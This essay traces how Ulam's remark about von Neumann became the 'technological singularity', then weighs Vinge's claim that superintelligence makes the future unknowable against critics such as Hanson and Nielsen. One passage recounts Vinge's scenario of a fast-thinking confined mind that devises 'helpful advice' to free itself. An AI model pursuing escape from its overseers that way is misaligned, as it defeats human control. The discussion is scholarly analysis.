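# Von Neumann's remark on accelerating progress, and whether superintelligence makes the future unpredictable

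## What von Neumann said, and how it became a claim about prediction

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of runaway technological change. Writers disagree about what would mark it. Some point to the speed of progress, and others to the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. Still others say that past some date, nobody can know in advance what the world will be like. Many of them trace the idea to John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician who did foundational work in quantum theory and game theory and helped develop early electronic computers.

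The link to von Neumann rests on one sentence that his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician, wrote after von Neumann's death. Over the next sixty years, other writers attributed Ulam's wording to von Neumann, applied it to artificial intelligence and read it as a claim about forecasting. That claim may still be right, but it needs its own arguments because Ulam offered none.

### Ulam's sentence

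The source is Ulam's (1958) memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, published in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalls that one conversation "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live. These gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue."

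That is everything Ulam reported about the conversation. He gave no date or place, and he did not say who held which opinion. The word "singularity" may have been von Neumann's, or it may have been Ulam's way of summing up the conversation. Ulam did use quotation marks when he had von Neumann's words to give. The sentence just before the one about the singularity quotes von Neumann's worry that civilization may stop valuing abstract science: "The interests of humanity may change." Ulam then describes the conversation in his own voice, without quotation marks.

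Ulam seems to have been happy with the wording. The correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) includes the typed draft that Ulam mailed on December 30, 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, then head of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. Ulam apologized for having written it in haste, but Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word." Ulam still made a number of changes, including some on the same page as the singularity sentence, but that sentence is identical in the draft and in print. So the draft contains no fuller version of it, and no editor garbled it.

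Ulam also does not mention thinking machines in the sentence. Two or three pages later he describes von Neumann's work on computing, his unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system, but he does not connect any of that with the conversation.

Ulam wrote that human affairs as we know them could not *continue*, not that nobody could predict what would replace them. Either claim can be true without the other. Engineers who are about to flood a valley for a reservoir know that village life there cannot continue, but they also know quite precisely what the valley will look like afterwards. Conversely, nobody can forecast the weather six weeks from now in detail, but weather as we know it will continue.

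### The reading from complex analysis

One can read the sentence as a claim about prediction by starting from a phrase on the memoir's next page. Von Neumann read ancient history obsessively, and Ulam thought this knowledge shaped his views of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation."

Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known. For any x between −1 and 1, the endless sum 1 + x + x² + x³ + … approaches 1/(1 − x). At x = ½, for example, both equal 2. At x = −3 the sum swings back and forth ever more widely and never settles on a value, but the formula still gives ¼, so it extends the function to points where the sum fails. If two smooth functions of this kind, called analytic, agree on one small patch, they agree on any connected region where both exist, a result known as a uniqueness theorem. Perfect knowledge of a small patch therefore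 determines the function over a much larger region. A mathematician might naturally use this image to describe a friend who knew the past in minute detail and reasoned from it to the future.

Without the formula, one can still extend the function step by step, by writing a new sum centered on a different point. A sum centered on −½ works from −2 up to 1, and one centered on −1½ works from −4 up to 1. Moving the center left extends the range on the left, but the right edge stays at 1 because the function blows up there, and no such sum can reach past a point where that happens. The point x = 1 is a singularity. Mathematicians can often get to the far side by leaving the ordinary number line and going around through the complex numbers. Someone extrapolating history has only the one line of time, so if the comparison holds at all, they cannot go around a singularity in this way.

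The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder takes the word "essential" literally too. In *What is a singularity?* (Backreaction, 2014), she explains that "essential singularity" is a technical term for one that cannot be removed by multiplying the function by a power of x. Her example is e^(−1/x) at x = 0. As x falls toward zero from above, the function, its slope and every higher derivative go to zero. Someone who knew only those values could not tell the function from one that is zero everywhere. Hossenfelder concludes that von Neumann was probably referring to a breakdown of predictability.

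This reading is an interpretation, because Ulam did not connect the two passages himself. It is attractive because both men were mathematicians and Ulam's draft said "analytic prolongation," another name for the same operation, so he evidently had the technical idea in mind. But a paragraph about von Neumann's sense of humor separates the passages, and the remark about continuation concerns political and military forecasts, which Ulam remembered as mostly right up to 1945 and too gloomy afterwards. "Essential" is also an ordinary adjective, so "some essential singularity" may mean no more than a fundamental break. Hossenfelder herself counts about 17 definitions of the technological singularity now in circulation and finds that none of them involves an actual singularity, in mathematics or in physics.

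### What von Neumann published himself

*Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) is better evidence of what von Neumann thought. He wrote the essay for the business magazine Fortune while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and in it he described a crisis that comes from accelerating progress running into a fixed limit.

Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, easier control of processes and faster communication, each of which made the others more effective. He thought people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things over a wider area in the same amount of time, rather than to do things sooner, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. Firms, armies and states grew as a result. As long as there was new territory to grow into, this growth absorbed the strains that new technology caused. But the earth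 has a fixed size, and by the middle of the twentieth century room to expand was running out. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a serious military setback. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

On this account, von Neumann expected technology to go on accelerating but thought the old method of living with it could not continue. This reading fits "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue" rather well, and it requires neither complex analysis nor thinking machines. It is still a guess about the conversation, since nobody knows whether the two men talked before or after he wrote the essay, or whether they discussed the essay's subject.

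The essay also addresses prediction directly. Von Neumann wrote that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis would end, or what would come after it. He thought it presumptuous to say firmly whether war would break out before 1980. Toward the end, he wrote more generally that even smaller technological changes than the ones then on the way had transformed political and social relationships, and that experience showed such transformations are "not a priori predictable." He added that most people's first guesses about them turn out wrong.

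Yet the same essay is full of forecasts. Von Neumann wrote that energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air," and that automatic control would spread through industry and planning. He thought deliberate intervention in the climate would probably also come within a few decades, and would merge nations' affairs more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had. He was willing to predict what machines would do and the general direction of their effects, but declined to predict the politics and society that would result. For the same reason, he offered no general cure beyond good day-to-day judgment.

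He based his pessimism about foresight on past experience with ordinary inventions. On his view, the effects of technology on society were already unpredictable in 1955, and had been for as long as people had been inventing things. The essay does not contain the later idea that foresight works tolerably well now but will fail at some particular future event.

In the Fortune essay, von Neumann wrote nothing about machines that think or design their successors, although he knew better than almost anyone how fast computers were improving. In a separate article on atomic defense, he estimated that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which makes a thousandfold increase in ten years. In the Fortune essay, he described machines with as many as 10,000 vacuum tubes and expected them to run industrial processes and help with economic planning.

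### How the sentence became a quotation about AI

The idea of a machine that designs its successor came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

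Later writers usually use the term "superintelligence" for a mind, typically an AI, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good's argument is about how fast machines would improve, which is a separate question from whether anyone could foresee the results.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Ulam's sentence with Good's machine in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He presented the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann and warned that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress," not of superhuman intellect, so readers could tell that the connection with superhuman minds was Vinge's own. He also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity," which nobody can establish from the memoir.

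Most readers of later books did not get that warning. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did the most to popularize the singularity, printed the sentence in quotation marks in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as something von Neumann had said. He dropped the opening words about a conversation and replaced the middle with an ellipsis, so that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. These cuts turned Ulam's description of what two people had discussed into an assertion by von Neumann. Kurzweil then credited von Neumann with observing that progress is exponential, meaning that it grows at a constant percentage rate. Ulam had written only "ever accelerating," and progress can accelerate without being exponential.

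(A hyphen gives a faint hint of how the sentence traveled. Ulam wrote "ever accelerating" as two words. A magazine version of Vinge's essay, *Technological Singularity*, has "ever-accelerating," and so does Kurzweil. Perhaps some people copied Vinge and never opened the memoir. Any copy editor might have added it, though.)

Later sources introduced errors. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Smith points to a list of AI quotations by Rob Toews that presents the sentence as von Neumann's own and dates it to 1958, although von Neumann died in February 1957. The version Smith reproduces omits the opening and changes Ulam's "which gives" to "give," making the words a complete sentence. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, a trade-press explainer, credits Ulam but dates the conversation itself to 1958, after von Neumann's death.

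Two other changes matter more for the question of prediction. First, Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, cut the words "as we know them," so that human affairs could not continue, and remarked that the singularity could be another name for doomsday. With those words included, the sentence is about transformation, and extinction is only one possibility. The second change is the addition of unpredictability. Poundstone wrote that, in Ulam and von Neumann's "original sense," the singularity is an event "not to be predicted from anything that came before." Someone who accepts the reading from complex analysis could defend that as an inference, but as a report of the original sense it goes well beyond what Ulam wrote.

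Eden (2016) even called the sentence "Von Neumann's canonical definition" in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He also wrote that von Neumann had "forecasted" the singularity's arrival. Ulam had reported an "appearance of approaching" a singularity, which is weaker than a forecast.

### The black-hole comparison

Much of the talk of unpredictability relies on a comparison with black holes. A black hole's gravity is so strong that nothing inside its boundary, the event horizon, can escape, so no light or other signal from inside reaches an observer who stays outside. Eden writes that people cannot foresee what follows a technological singularity, just as they cannot see into a black hole before crossing the horizon. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* credits von Neumann with being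 the first to speak of a "looming event horizon," but Ulam mentions neither a horizon nor a black hole.

The comparison does not help the case much as physics. Backreaction points out that a black hole's singularity is at its center, not at its horizon, and that predictability does not break down at the horizon. A traveler falling through would notice nothing special there, except that getting out again is impossible. The horizon blocks the view from outside, but physicists can still use the theory of relativity to work out what happens to the traveler for some way further in. Forecasters already have to infer everything they know about the future. If the arrival of superintelligence were like an event horizon in the strict sense, it would therefore block only direct observation, which forecasters have never had.

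The center of the black hole would be a better image, because the equations do break down there. But most physicists think this means the theory is incomplete, and they expect a better one to remove the singularity. An analogy with the center would then suggest that people need a new model of the future, but not whether they can find one.

### Two claims about the future, and what a forecast is about

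People who say superintelligence makes the future unpredictable may mean one of two things. The *impossibility claim* is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after superintelligence. The *difficulty claim* is that forecasts become less reliable or less detailed as progress speeds up.

The same writer can shift within a page between suggesting that prediction is impossible and saying that it is difficult. Kurzweil uses the image of an event horizon, which suggests impossibility, and then reports that he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the horizon. Vinge, in his lecture notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), wrote that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before." The word "less" makes this a claim about difficulty. Poundstone's wording suggests that prediction is impossible.

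The impossibility claim and the difficulty claim require very different evidence. A single dependable and useful statement about the world after superintelligence would refute the impossibility claim, even if we could predict nothing else about that world. The statement that the laws of physics will still hold is dependable, but it isn't useful unless something more specific follows from it that helps people make decisions. The difficulty claim is a matter of degree, so one counterexample doesn't refute it. Testing it requires comparing how well forecasts do when progress is slow and when it is fast.

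The subject of the forecast also matters. A forecast may be about a date, such as the year in which some machine will exist, about details, such as which company builds the machine, how it works and what laws follow, or about a broad outcome, such as whether humans will still be in charge. Success with one of these does not guarantee success with another. Everyone knows when the next scheduled election will be, even though often nobody knows who will win. Someone who pours cream into coffee knows that it will end up an even brown but cannot predict the swirls that form first.

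A *prediction horizon* is the point in the future beyond which a given forecaster can no longer make useful forecasts about a given question. The same forecaster may have a horizon of a few years for details and a much longer one for some broad outcome, and a better-informed forecaster may see further on both. The phrase "the future becomes unpredictable" doesn't specify the forecaster or the question.

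In his paper, Good predicted both a broad outcome and a date. He wrote that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his timing but leaves open whether he was right about the outcome.

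## The view that nothing can be foreseen past superhuman intelligence

Vinge accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but thought Good had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences." Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He concluded that people could not foresee what would happen after such a machine arrived. Vinge did more than any other writer to spread this claim, although he put it in stronger and weaker forms over the four decades before his death in 2024.

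### From the Omni column to the NASA paper

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he wrote a short opinion column about it for the magazine Omni. He calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the column's main passage, which opens by predicting that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. Vinge wrote that history would then reach a transition as "impenetrable" as the center of a black hole, after which people would no longer understand the world. He added the comparison with the event horizon later.

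Vinge argued the case at length in the paper he gave at a NASA symposium in March 1993. The paper starts from the claim that technology will produce minds smarter than any human. These might be computers alone, large networks together with their users, people linked very closely to computers, or people whom biologists had improved. Vinge expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030, and he thought no one could prevent it if it was possible at all. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

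The new minds would then take over invention. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die with it, which takes generations. People can test a design in their heads instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought machines that could run such tests much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

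Vinge wrote that the arrival of these minds is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He explained little of why in the paper, but in 2001 he told the science-fiction magazine Locus, in an interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, that things would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us." This reasoning can be extended. Economists, generals and historians all use models of what people want, how fast they think and what they tend to overlook. These models have been of some use because human beings have had every idea and made every decision. Once other minds do most of the inventing and deciding, the models no longer describe the main actors.

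This is a good reason to distrust the old models, but it doesn't show that nobody can build new ones. Astronomers discarded the earth-centered model of the planets and eventually predicted the planets' positions better than before. The magazine version of the paper, *Technological Singularity*, has "our old models" where the NASA version has "our models." The word "old" leaves room for new models, though it is unclear whether Vinge or an editor added it. Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event. The analogy he gave was the rise of humankind among the animals.

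For the same reason, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about ordinary progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed," followed by an end to progress, much as the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Machines would become too complicated for people to keep improving them. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he added that if nobody makes or becomes anything smarter than a human, progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen either. In his account, superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable, and rapid progress is a consequence of that intelligence.

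### The opaque wall

Vinge believed that science-fiction writers had run into the problem first. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to stay consistent with known science, so they have to work out specifically what technology may do. Vinge reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future." They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to a time after humans. In the Omni column he had already suggested a way around this, telling writers that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough that readers can still understand the world.

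Novelists found other ways around the wall. Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) follows people who emerge from devices that stop time to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. The Long Now Foundation calls the disappearance the central mystery, and the SF Encyclopedia notes that Vinge only implies the answer, a singularity that his characters skipped. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), characters who remain essentially human watch the transformation from outside, and in his *Singularity Sky* (2003), it happens well before the story begins. Vinge later set novels in a galaxy with a "Slow Zone," where technical progress levels off within a few hundred years.

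The wall is evidence about the particular kind of foresight a novelist needs. A novelist has to decide what characters want and what they say at a given moment, and readers must be able to care about it. A forecaster can manage with much less. Vinge couldn't write a convincing conversation between superhuman minds, but he did predict that people would not be in charge of them.

### Goldfish, ants and Mark Twain

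Vinge's favorite comparison was with goldfish. He told Orban that a goldfish could not understand their interview. He also liked to say that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but no amount of explaining would work on a goldfish. Vinge argued that new inventions have always had consequences nobody expected, and that people could understand those consequences once they happened, but would not be able to after superhuman intelligence.

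The comparison is about understanding, which differs from prediction. Twain could have understood our world, but he could not have forecast it in much detail. A goldfish that swims to the surface when its owner approaches correctly predicts the behavior of a being it will never understand. Finney (1998), a programmer who took part in an email discussion of Vinge's ideas, similarly wrote that even if people are like ants to the new minds, they may still predict some aspects of those minds' behavior, as ants do with humans.

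That reply has a weakness. The goldfish has learned from hundreds of feedings, but it can't tell when they will stop because it can't understand the reasons, such as a vacation or a move to another city. People have no experience of what follows superintelligence, so they have to forecast it by reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson attacked the comparison on roughly the grounds that people can reason this way and goldfish can't.

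### A faster mind and a different mind

In 1993 Vinge distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human." *Weak superhumanity* is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind of a different kind, and he found it hard to say precisely what that would be like.

Vinge introduced "weak superhumanity", his term for a mind that thinks much faster than a human, while arguing that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He compared it to a person confined at home, with a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he thought, such a person would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but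 at that speed three weeks would give it more than fifty thousand years of thought.

To illustrate strong superhumanity, Vinge asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously. A thousand years of "doggy living" would presumably give it no human insight, so speed alone cannot turn one kind of mind into another. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and the size of a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem.

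Only strong superhumanity gives any support to the claim that prediction is impossible. A fast human mind still wants and reasons as people do, so what we know about people still applies to it. Vinge's prison story depends on this. He predicted that the prisoner would get out because a person would try to, and he didn't need to know what the helpful advice would be. A forecaster can't work out the timing and details of what a fast mind will do, since nobody has fifty thousand years to think through the same moves. This is a serious loss, but it makes prediction difficult rather than impossible.

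In *Singularity*, a message to the same email discussion, Vinge (1998) applied the distinction to uploads, which are human minds copied into software. He wrote that the most conservative version of uploading gives only weak superhumanity, because the copies run faster without becoming "much greater within themselves." But people outside would still face a form of superhumanity. A society of fast human minds might also build minds of another kind, so a forecaster who can follow the uploads may not be able to follow what they make. Vinge had allowed for something similar with the dog, saying that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired its mind before running it at high speed.

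Vinge speculated even about strong superhumanity, writing that thinking about it would produce "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world." He guessed that the new era would not fit ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging minds, and that much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost. Two years later, he stated the claim that prediction is impossible in its strongest form, telling Kelly (1995) in *Singular Visionary* that he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point."

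### Yudkowsky's version

In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from thirteen people. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who later helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He explained why the old models would fail, which Vinge had mostly not done.

Yudkowsky argued that when people imagine an unfamiliar future, they change one thing and fill in the rest with what is normal. He traced what is normal back to evolution, physics on the everyday scale and game theory among mortals, meaning how separate agents with limited means compete and cooperate. He thought none of these would survive. A superintelligence could override anything that evolution had built into living things. It would also have reason to rearrange matter. A basketball in flight uses a vast number of particles, each of which could be computing something, to trace a curve that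 a simple calculation would give. Once someone had turned that matter into a computer that could simulate the basketball and still have enormous capacity to spare, nobody would turn it back. As for game theory, Yudkowsky asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, scarce resources or even more than one agent.

He therefore proposed that anyone who argues about life after the singularity must be able to program the argument into an AI that starts as a blank slate. An argument that implicitly relies on human habits would fail this test. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu," a Zen reply that rejects the question.

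This is a better argument than the goldfish, because it identifies assumptions that a forecaster should stop making, but it doesn't show that forecasting is impossible. Yudkowsky made large forecasts himself when he predicted that human bodies and human civilization would disappear and that superintelligence would not leave matter in wasteful arrangements. The basketball example also depends on physics, since it assumes that matter has a capacity for computation that everyday objects leave unused. He only asked questions about game theory, but some reasoning about competition might still apply if resources were scarce even for a superintelligence. An argument from scarcity could also pass his blank-slate test, because it need not mention anything human.

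Yudkowsky later moved away from this position. Yudkowsky (2007) divided talk of the singularity into three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of the event-horizon school is that minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after them is "absolutely unpredictable," because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being at least as smart. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later tried to prove a similar claim. Yudkowsky listed Vinge as the event-horizon school's only advocate and placed himself and Good in the intelligence-explosion school.

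The strong claim of the intelligence-explosion school is that each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that intelligence rises rapidly until it meets physical limits. This is a forecast about the period after the first smarter-than-human mind, so it conflicts with the view that nothing about that period can be foreseen. Yudkowsky pointed out that the schools' strong claims tend to contradict each other, though he thought their core claims were compatible. In a later report on the intelligence explosion, he treated its course as an open research problem about how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He drew on evidence including the evolution of human ancestors to estimate how an explosion might go, although in 1998 he had cited evolution as something that superintelligence would sweep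 away.

### What Vinge conceded in September 1998

Vinge replied to each of Hanson's thirteen commentators. He wrote that most earlier critics had doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. These commentators were more willing to accept that possibility, and objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. One of them, the physicist Michael Nielsen, thought people could clearly make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

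Vinge replied by reducing his position to two points: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He called this the "mild form" of his claim and thought it still very credible. By "singularity" he meant a point at which a simple model stops working and people need "some more complicated description," even if nothing becomes infinite. This is a much weaker claim than that the future is completely unknowable.

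He did not abandon the stronger version, which his intuition still supported. But when Hanson suggested that a mind with human-level thought could understand higher minds at least in general terms, Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against it. He had also come to find a more modest picture of superhumans increasingly plausible. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman mind might be similar on a larger scale. The part that makes decisions might be no deeper than a person, while a far more complex organization underneath gave it extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge found this "fairly imaginable." He also accepted Nielsen's point that some clearly stated goals are out of reach even for superhuman minds.

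Vinge told the email discussion that his two points left the form of the world after humans "not at all specified or restricted," and that he still enjoyed guessing about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. He ranked several scenarios by likelihood, putting a very sudden takeoff spread across many small computers first and no singularity at all second, because people never learn to manage complex software. That ranking is about whether and how superhuman minds arrive, so it is consistent with the view that nothing can be foreseen after they do.

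In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies, he speculated about the world after superhuman intelligence. He imagined billions of linked minds that merge for a large task and then split up again. He compared them to bacteria, which share useful genes so freely that little is ever lost, and to business corporations, where the losers' knowledge can survive. He wrote that this world is in one sense "beyond human knowing", but in the next sentence he said that the past contains hints of it.

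"Less understandable" is a claim of degree, so the restatement belongs with the difficulty claim. The word "qualitatively" still separates Vinge from someone who expects foresight simply to fade with distance. He expected a break when superhuman minds appear, because models of human behavior would then stop describing the actors who matter most. I. J. Good's successors may be able to say how large the break is, but to reach the impossibility claim they would also have to assume that nobody can know anything useful about what a mind will do without understanding how it thinks. Vinge never defended that assumption, and the goldfish example counts against it, since a goldfish can expect food at feeding time without understanding the person who feeds it.

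He nevertheless returned to the stronger wording in two interviews. Soon after he retired from teaching, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side." Nearly twenty years after the NASA paper, he told the website Education Futures that his view had not changed since 1993 and spoke of "vast and unknowable change." He did not add an argument for this intuition in either interview.

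Vinge did offer Orban a qualification, which came from a 1982 conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec agreed with everything in Vinge's account except the word "singularity." He said that people who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and that he intended "to ride that curve." Vinge granted that the horizon might be "a moot point" if people became smarter during the change. Their horizon would then move as they did, but this doesn't help someone making a forecast today with ordinary human intelligence.

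But in his replies to the commentators, Vinge wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" than a sudden one and that he hoped for it. He added that if the transition was slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like was a matter of life and death. He could have been wrong about both, but someone who believed that nothing can be foreseen past superhuman intelligence would have no grounds for either opinion.

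## The view that foresight fades gradually

Several of the critics Vinge answered in September 1998 thought that people would foresee less and less of the future as it grew stranger, but would never reach a point where they could foresee nothing. Hanson (1998) brought the critics together in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* because, he wrote, conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, and after Vinge replied, anyone could join two weeks of discussion by email.

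### Fog without a wall

Hanson's own comment accepted much of Vinge's picture. He expected a wider variety of minds within a century, including uploads that run fast and alter themselves, and conceded that this might "somewhat thicken the fog of possibilities." But he saw "no sharp horizon." He also thought the word "unknowable" was harmful because it gave intelligent people an excuse to stop thinking at a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded anyone for thinking past it.

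Hanson (1998) had given his reasons two months earlier on the same email list, in a message headed *Re: The Singularity*. He argued that people don't organize their knowledge by the year it applies to. Someone who understands banking or art well knows things that will apply to those fields much later, even if nobody has written a book on the subject. People in 1998 also knew more about the year 2098 than people in 1898 did, and they would probably know still more in ten years. Since insight grows in small steps, he concluded, there is "no cliff beyond which we know *nothing*." He contrasted this with the earth's curve, which cuts off a view abruptly.

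The point about 2098 shows that forecasters learn more about a date as they approach it, but not that a person's knowledge at a single moment declines smoothly the further ahead they look. A company waiting for a court to rule on its merger may know a lot about the months before the ruling and much less about the months after. The managers' knowledge drops sharply at the ruling, but not to nothing, because they know the two main possibilities and can plan for both.

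Hanson was answering Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, who held that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, unless physics ruled it out. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. Clemmensen said he could look that up or ask an expert, but that there was no literature on the motives of superintelligences. Clemmensen (1998) also guessed that banking would be irrelevant to a single superintelligence, and that its art might differ from human art as much as human art differs from a chimpanzee's.

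Clemmensen's banking example is a fair objection, because expertise about banks is useless if there are no banks. But he reached that conclusion by reasoning about the world after superintelligence. If one mind runs everything, it has nobody to lend to, and if there are many minds, banks might still exist. Hanson needed only conditional statements like these to show that people can know something about that world in advance.

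### "Less predictable" and "unpredictable"

The argument between Hanson and Clemmensen depends on what "predictable" means. In his comment for the symposium, Michael Nielsen called an event predictable when people have grounds for giving its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. A few events, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are nearly certain, but most predictions are about less certain events. Before the 1996 US presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would.

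A small example shows how wide the range is between certainty and ignorance. Suppose one of four companies will lead an industry in thirty years, and a bookmaker offers odds of 3 to 1 on each. A gambler who bets $1 on company A wins $3 if A leads and loses the $1 otherwise.

| What the gambler can justify | A | B | C | D | Average gain on a $1 bet on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | $1.80 |
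| Fast progress | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | $0.60 |
| No foresight at all | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | $0.00 |

With fast progress, the gambler will be wrong more often than right and the forecast loses two-thirds of its value, but the bet is still good. The difficulty claim amounts to a move from the first row to the second. The impossibility claim is true only if something like the third row holds for every question that matters.

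The claim that nothing can be foreseen is hard to state consistently in terms of equal probabilities. If B, C and D are foreign companies, giving all four companies an equal chance of leading implies a 75% chance that the leader will be foreign. Equal probabilities under one way of dividing up the possibilities become unequal under another. Someone who thinks nothing can be foreseen therefore has to say, as Clemmensen did, that nobody can justify any probabilities. That position is consistent, but a single justified probability about something useful would refute it.

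Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would change everything at once. He defined a "dominant AI" as one that takes control of every area in which people care about being dominant, and he thought very intelligent beings might neither want to do that nor be able to. He gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If machines likewise settled in a niche that people barely use, parts of human life would remain as predictable as before. Nielsen was less confident about politics and economics under a dominant AI, noting that these are hard to forecast even in existing societies. His firmer examples came from the limits that physics and computer science place on any machine.

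### Whether people are on the goldfish's side of the line

Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish suggests that people will have no grounds for assigning probabilities. Hanson objected that the comparison assumes any creature is baffled by a much more intelligent one. Work on language, logic and computation suggests otherwise, because it distinguishes sharply between restricted systems, which do a few things, and general ones, which can express a huge range of claims and work out a huge range of results. A goldfish fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly about anything. Since people can think abstractly and know a fair amount about minds in general, Hanson expected them to grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. He added that groups already understand things that none of their members does.

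(Hanson is not alone in distrusting the ladder. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the familiar scale that runs from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence, which on that scale must beat people in practically every domain.)

Hanson's argument has a large jump between the fish and the person, so there might be another jump above the person. Computer science offers a reason to think there isn't. Once a computer can perform a small set of basic operations, people can program it to do any calculation that any other computer can do, given enough time and memory. This property is called Turing completeness. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the science-fiction writer suggests that something similar is true of minds. With enough patience to keep swapping floppy disks, he could make his 1988 Amiga do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside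 events in real time. He thought people with patience and a very large notebook could understand whatever a billion-year-old alien civilization had to tell them.

Sullivan (1998), who also wrote a comment for the symposium, had made the same argument in the July discussion. He reasoned that people can carry out the steps of a universal computer by hand, so a program they could never understand would have to do something beyond computation. Yet the usual reason for expecting AI is that thinking is computation. He wrote, "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer," but allowed an exception if "we run out of memory."

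Time is at least as serious a problem as memory. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that put the human brain at up to 10¹⁶ operations per second. If a machine ran at that upper figure, someone working through its operations by hand, at one per second, would need over 300 million years to cover one second of its thought. Sullivan recognized this problem and compared people to an old processor that deciphers a much newer one's secret keys when the keys change every day, so that each solution is obsolete when it arrives. He still counted that as understanding, which is reasonable if the aim is to follow a proof. But a forecaster needs the answer before the event, so for forecasting this limit amounts to a barrier.

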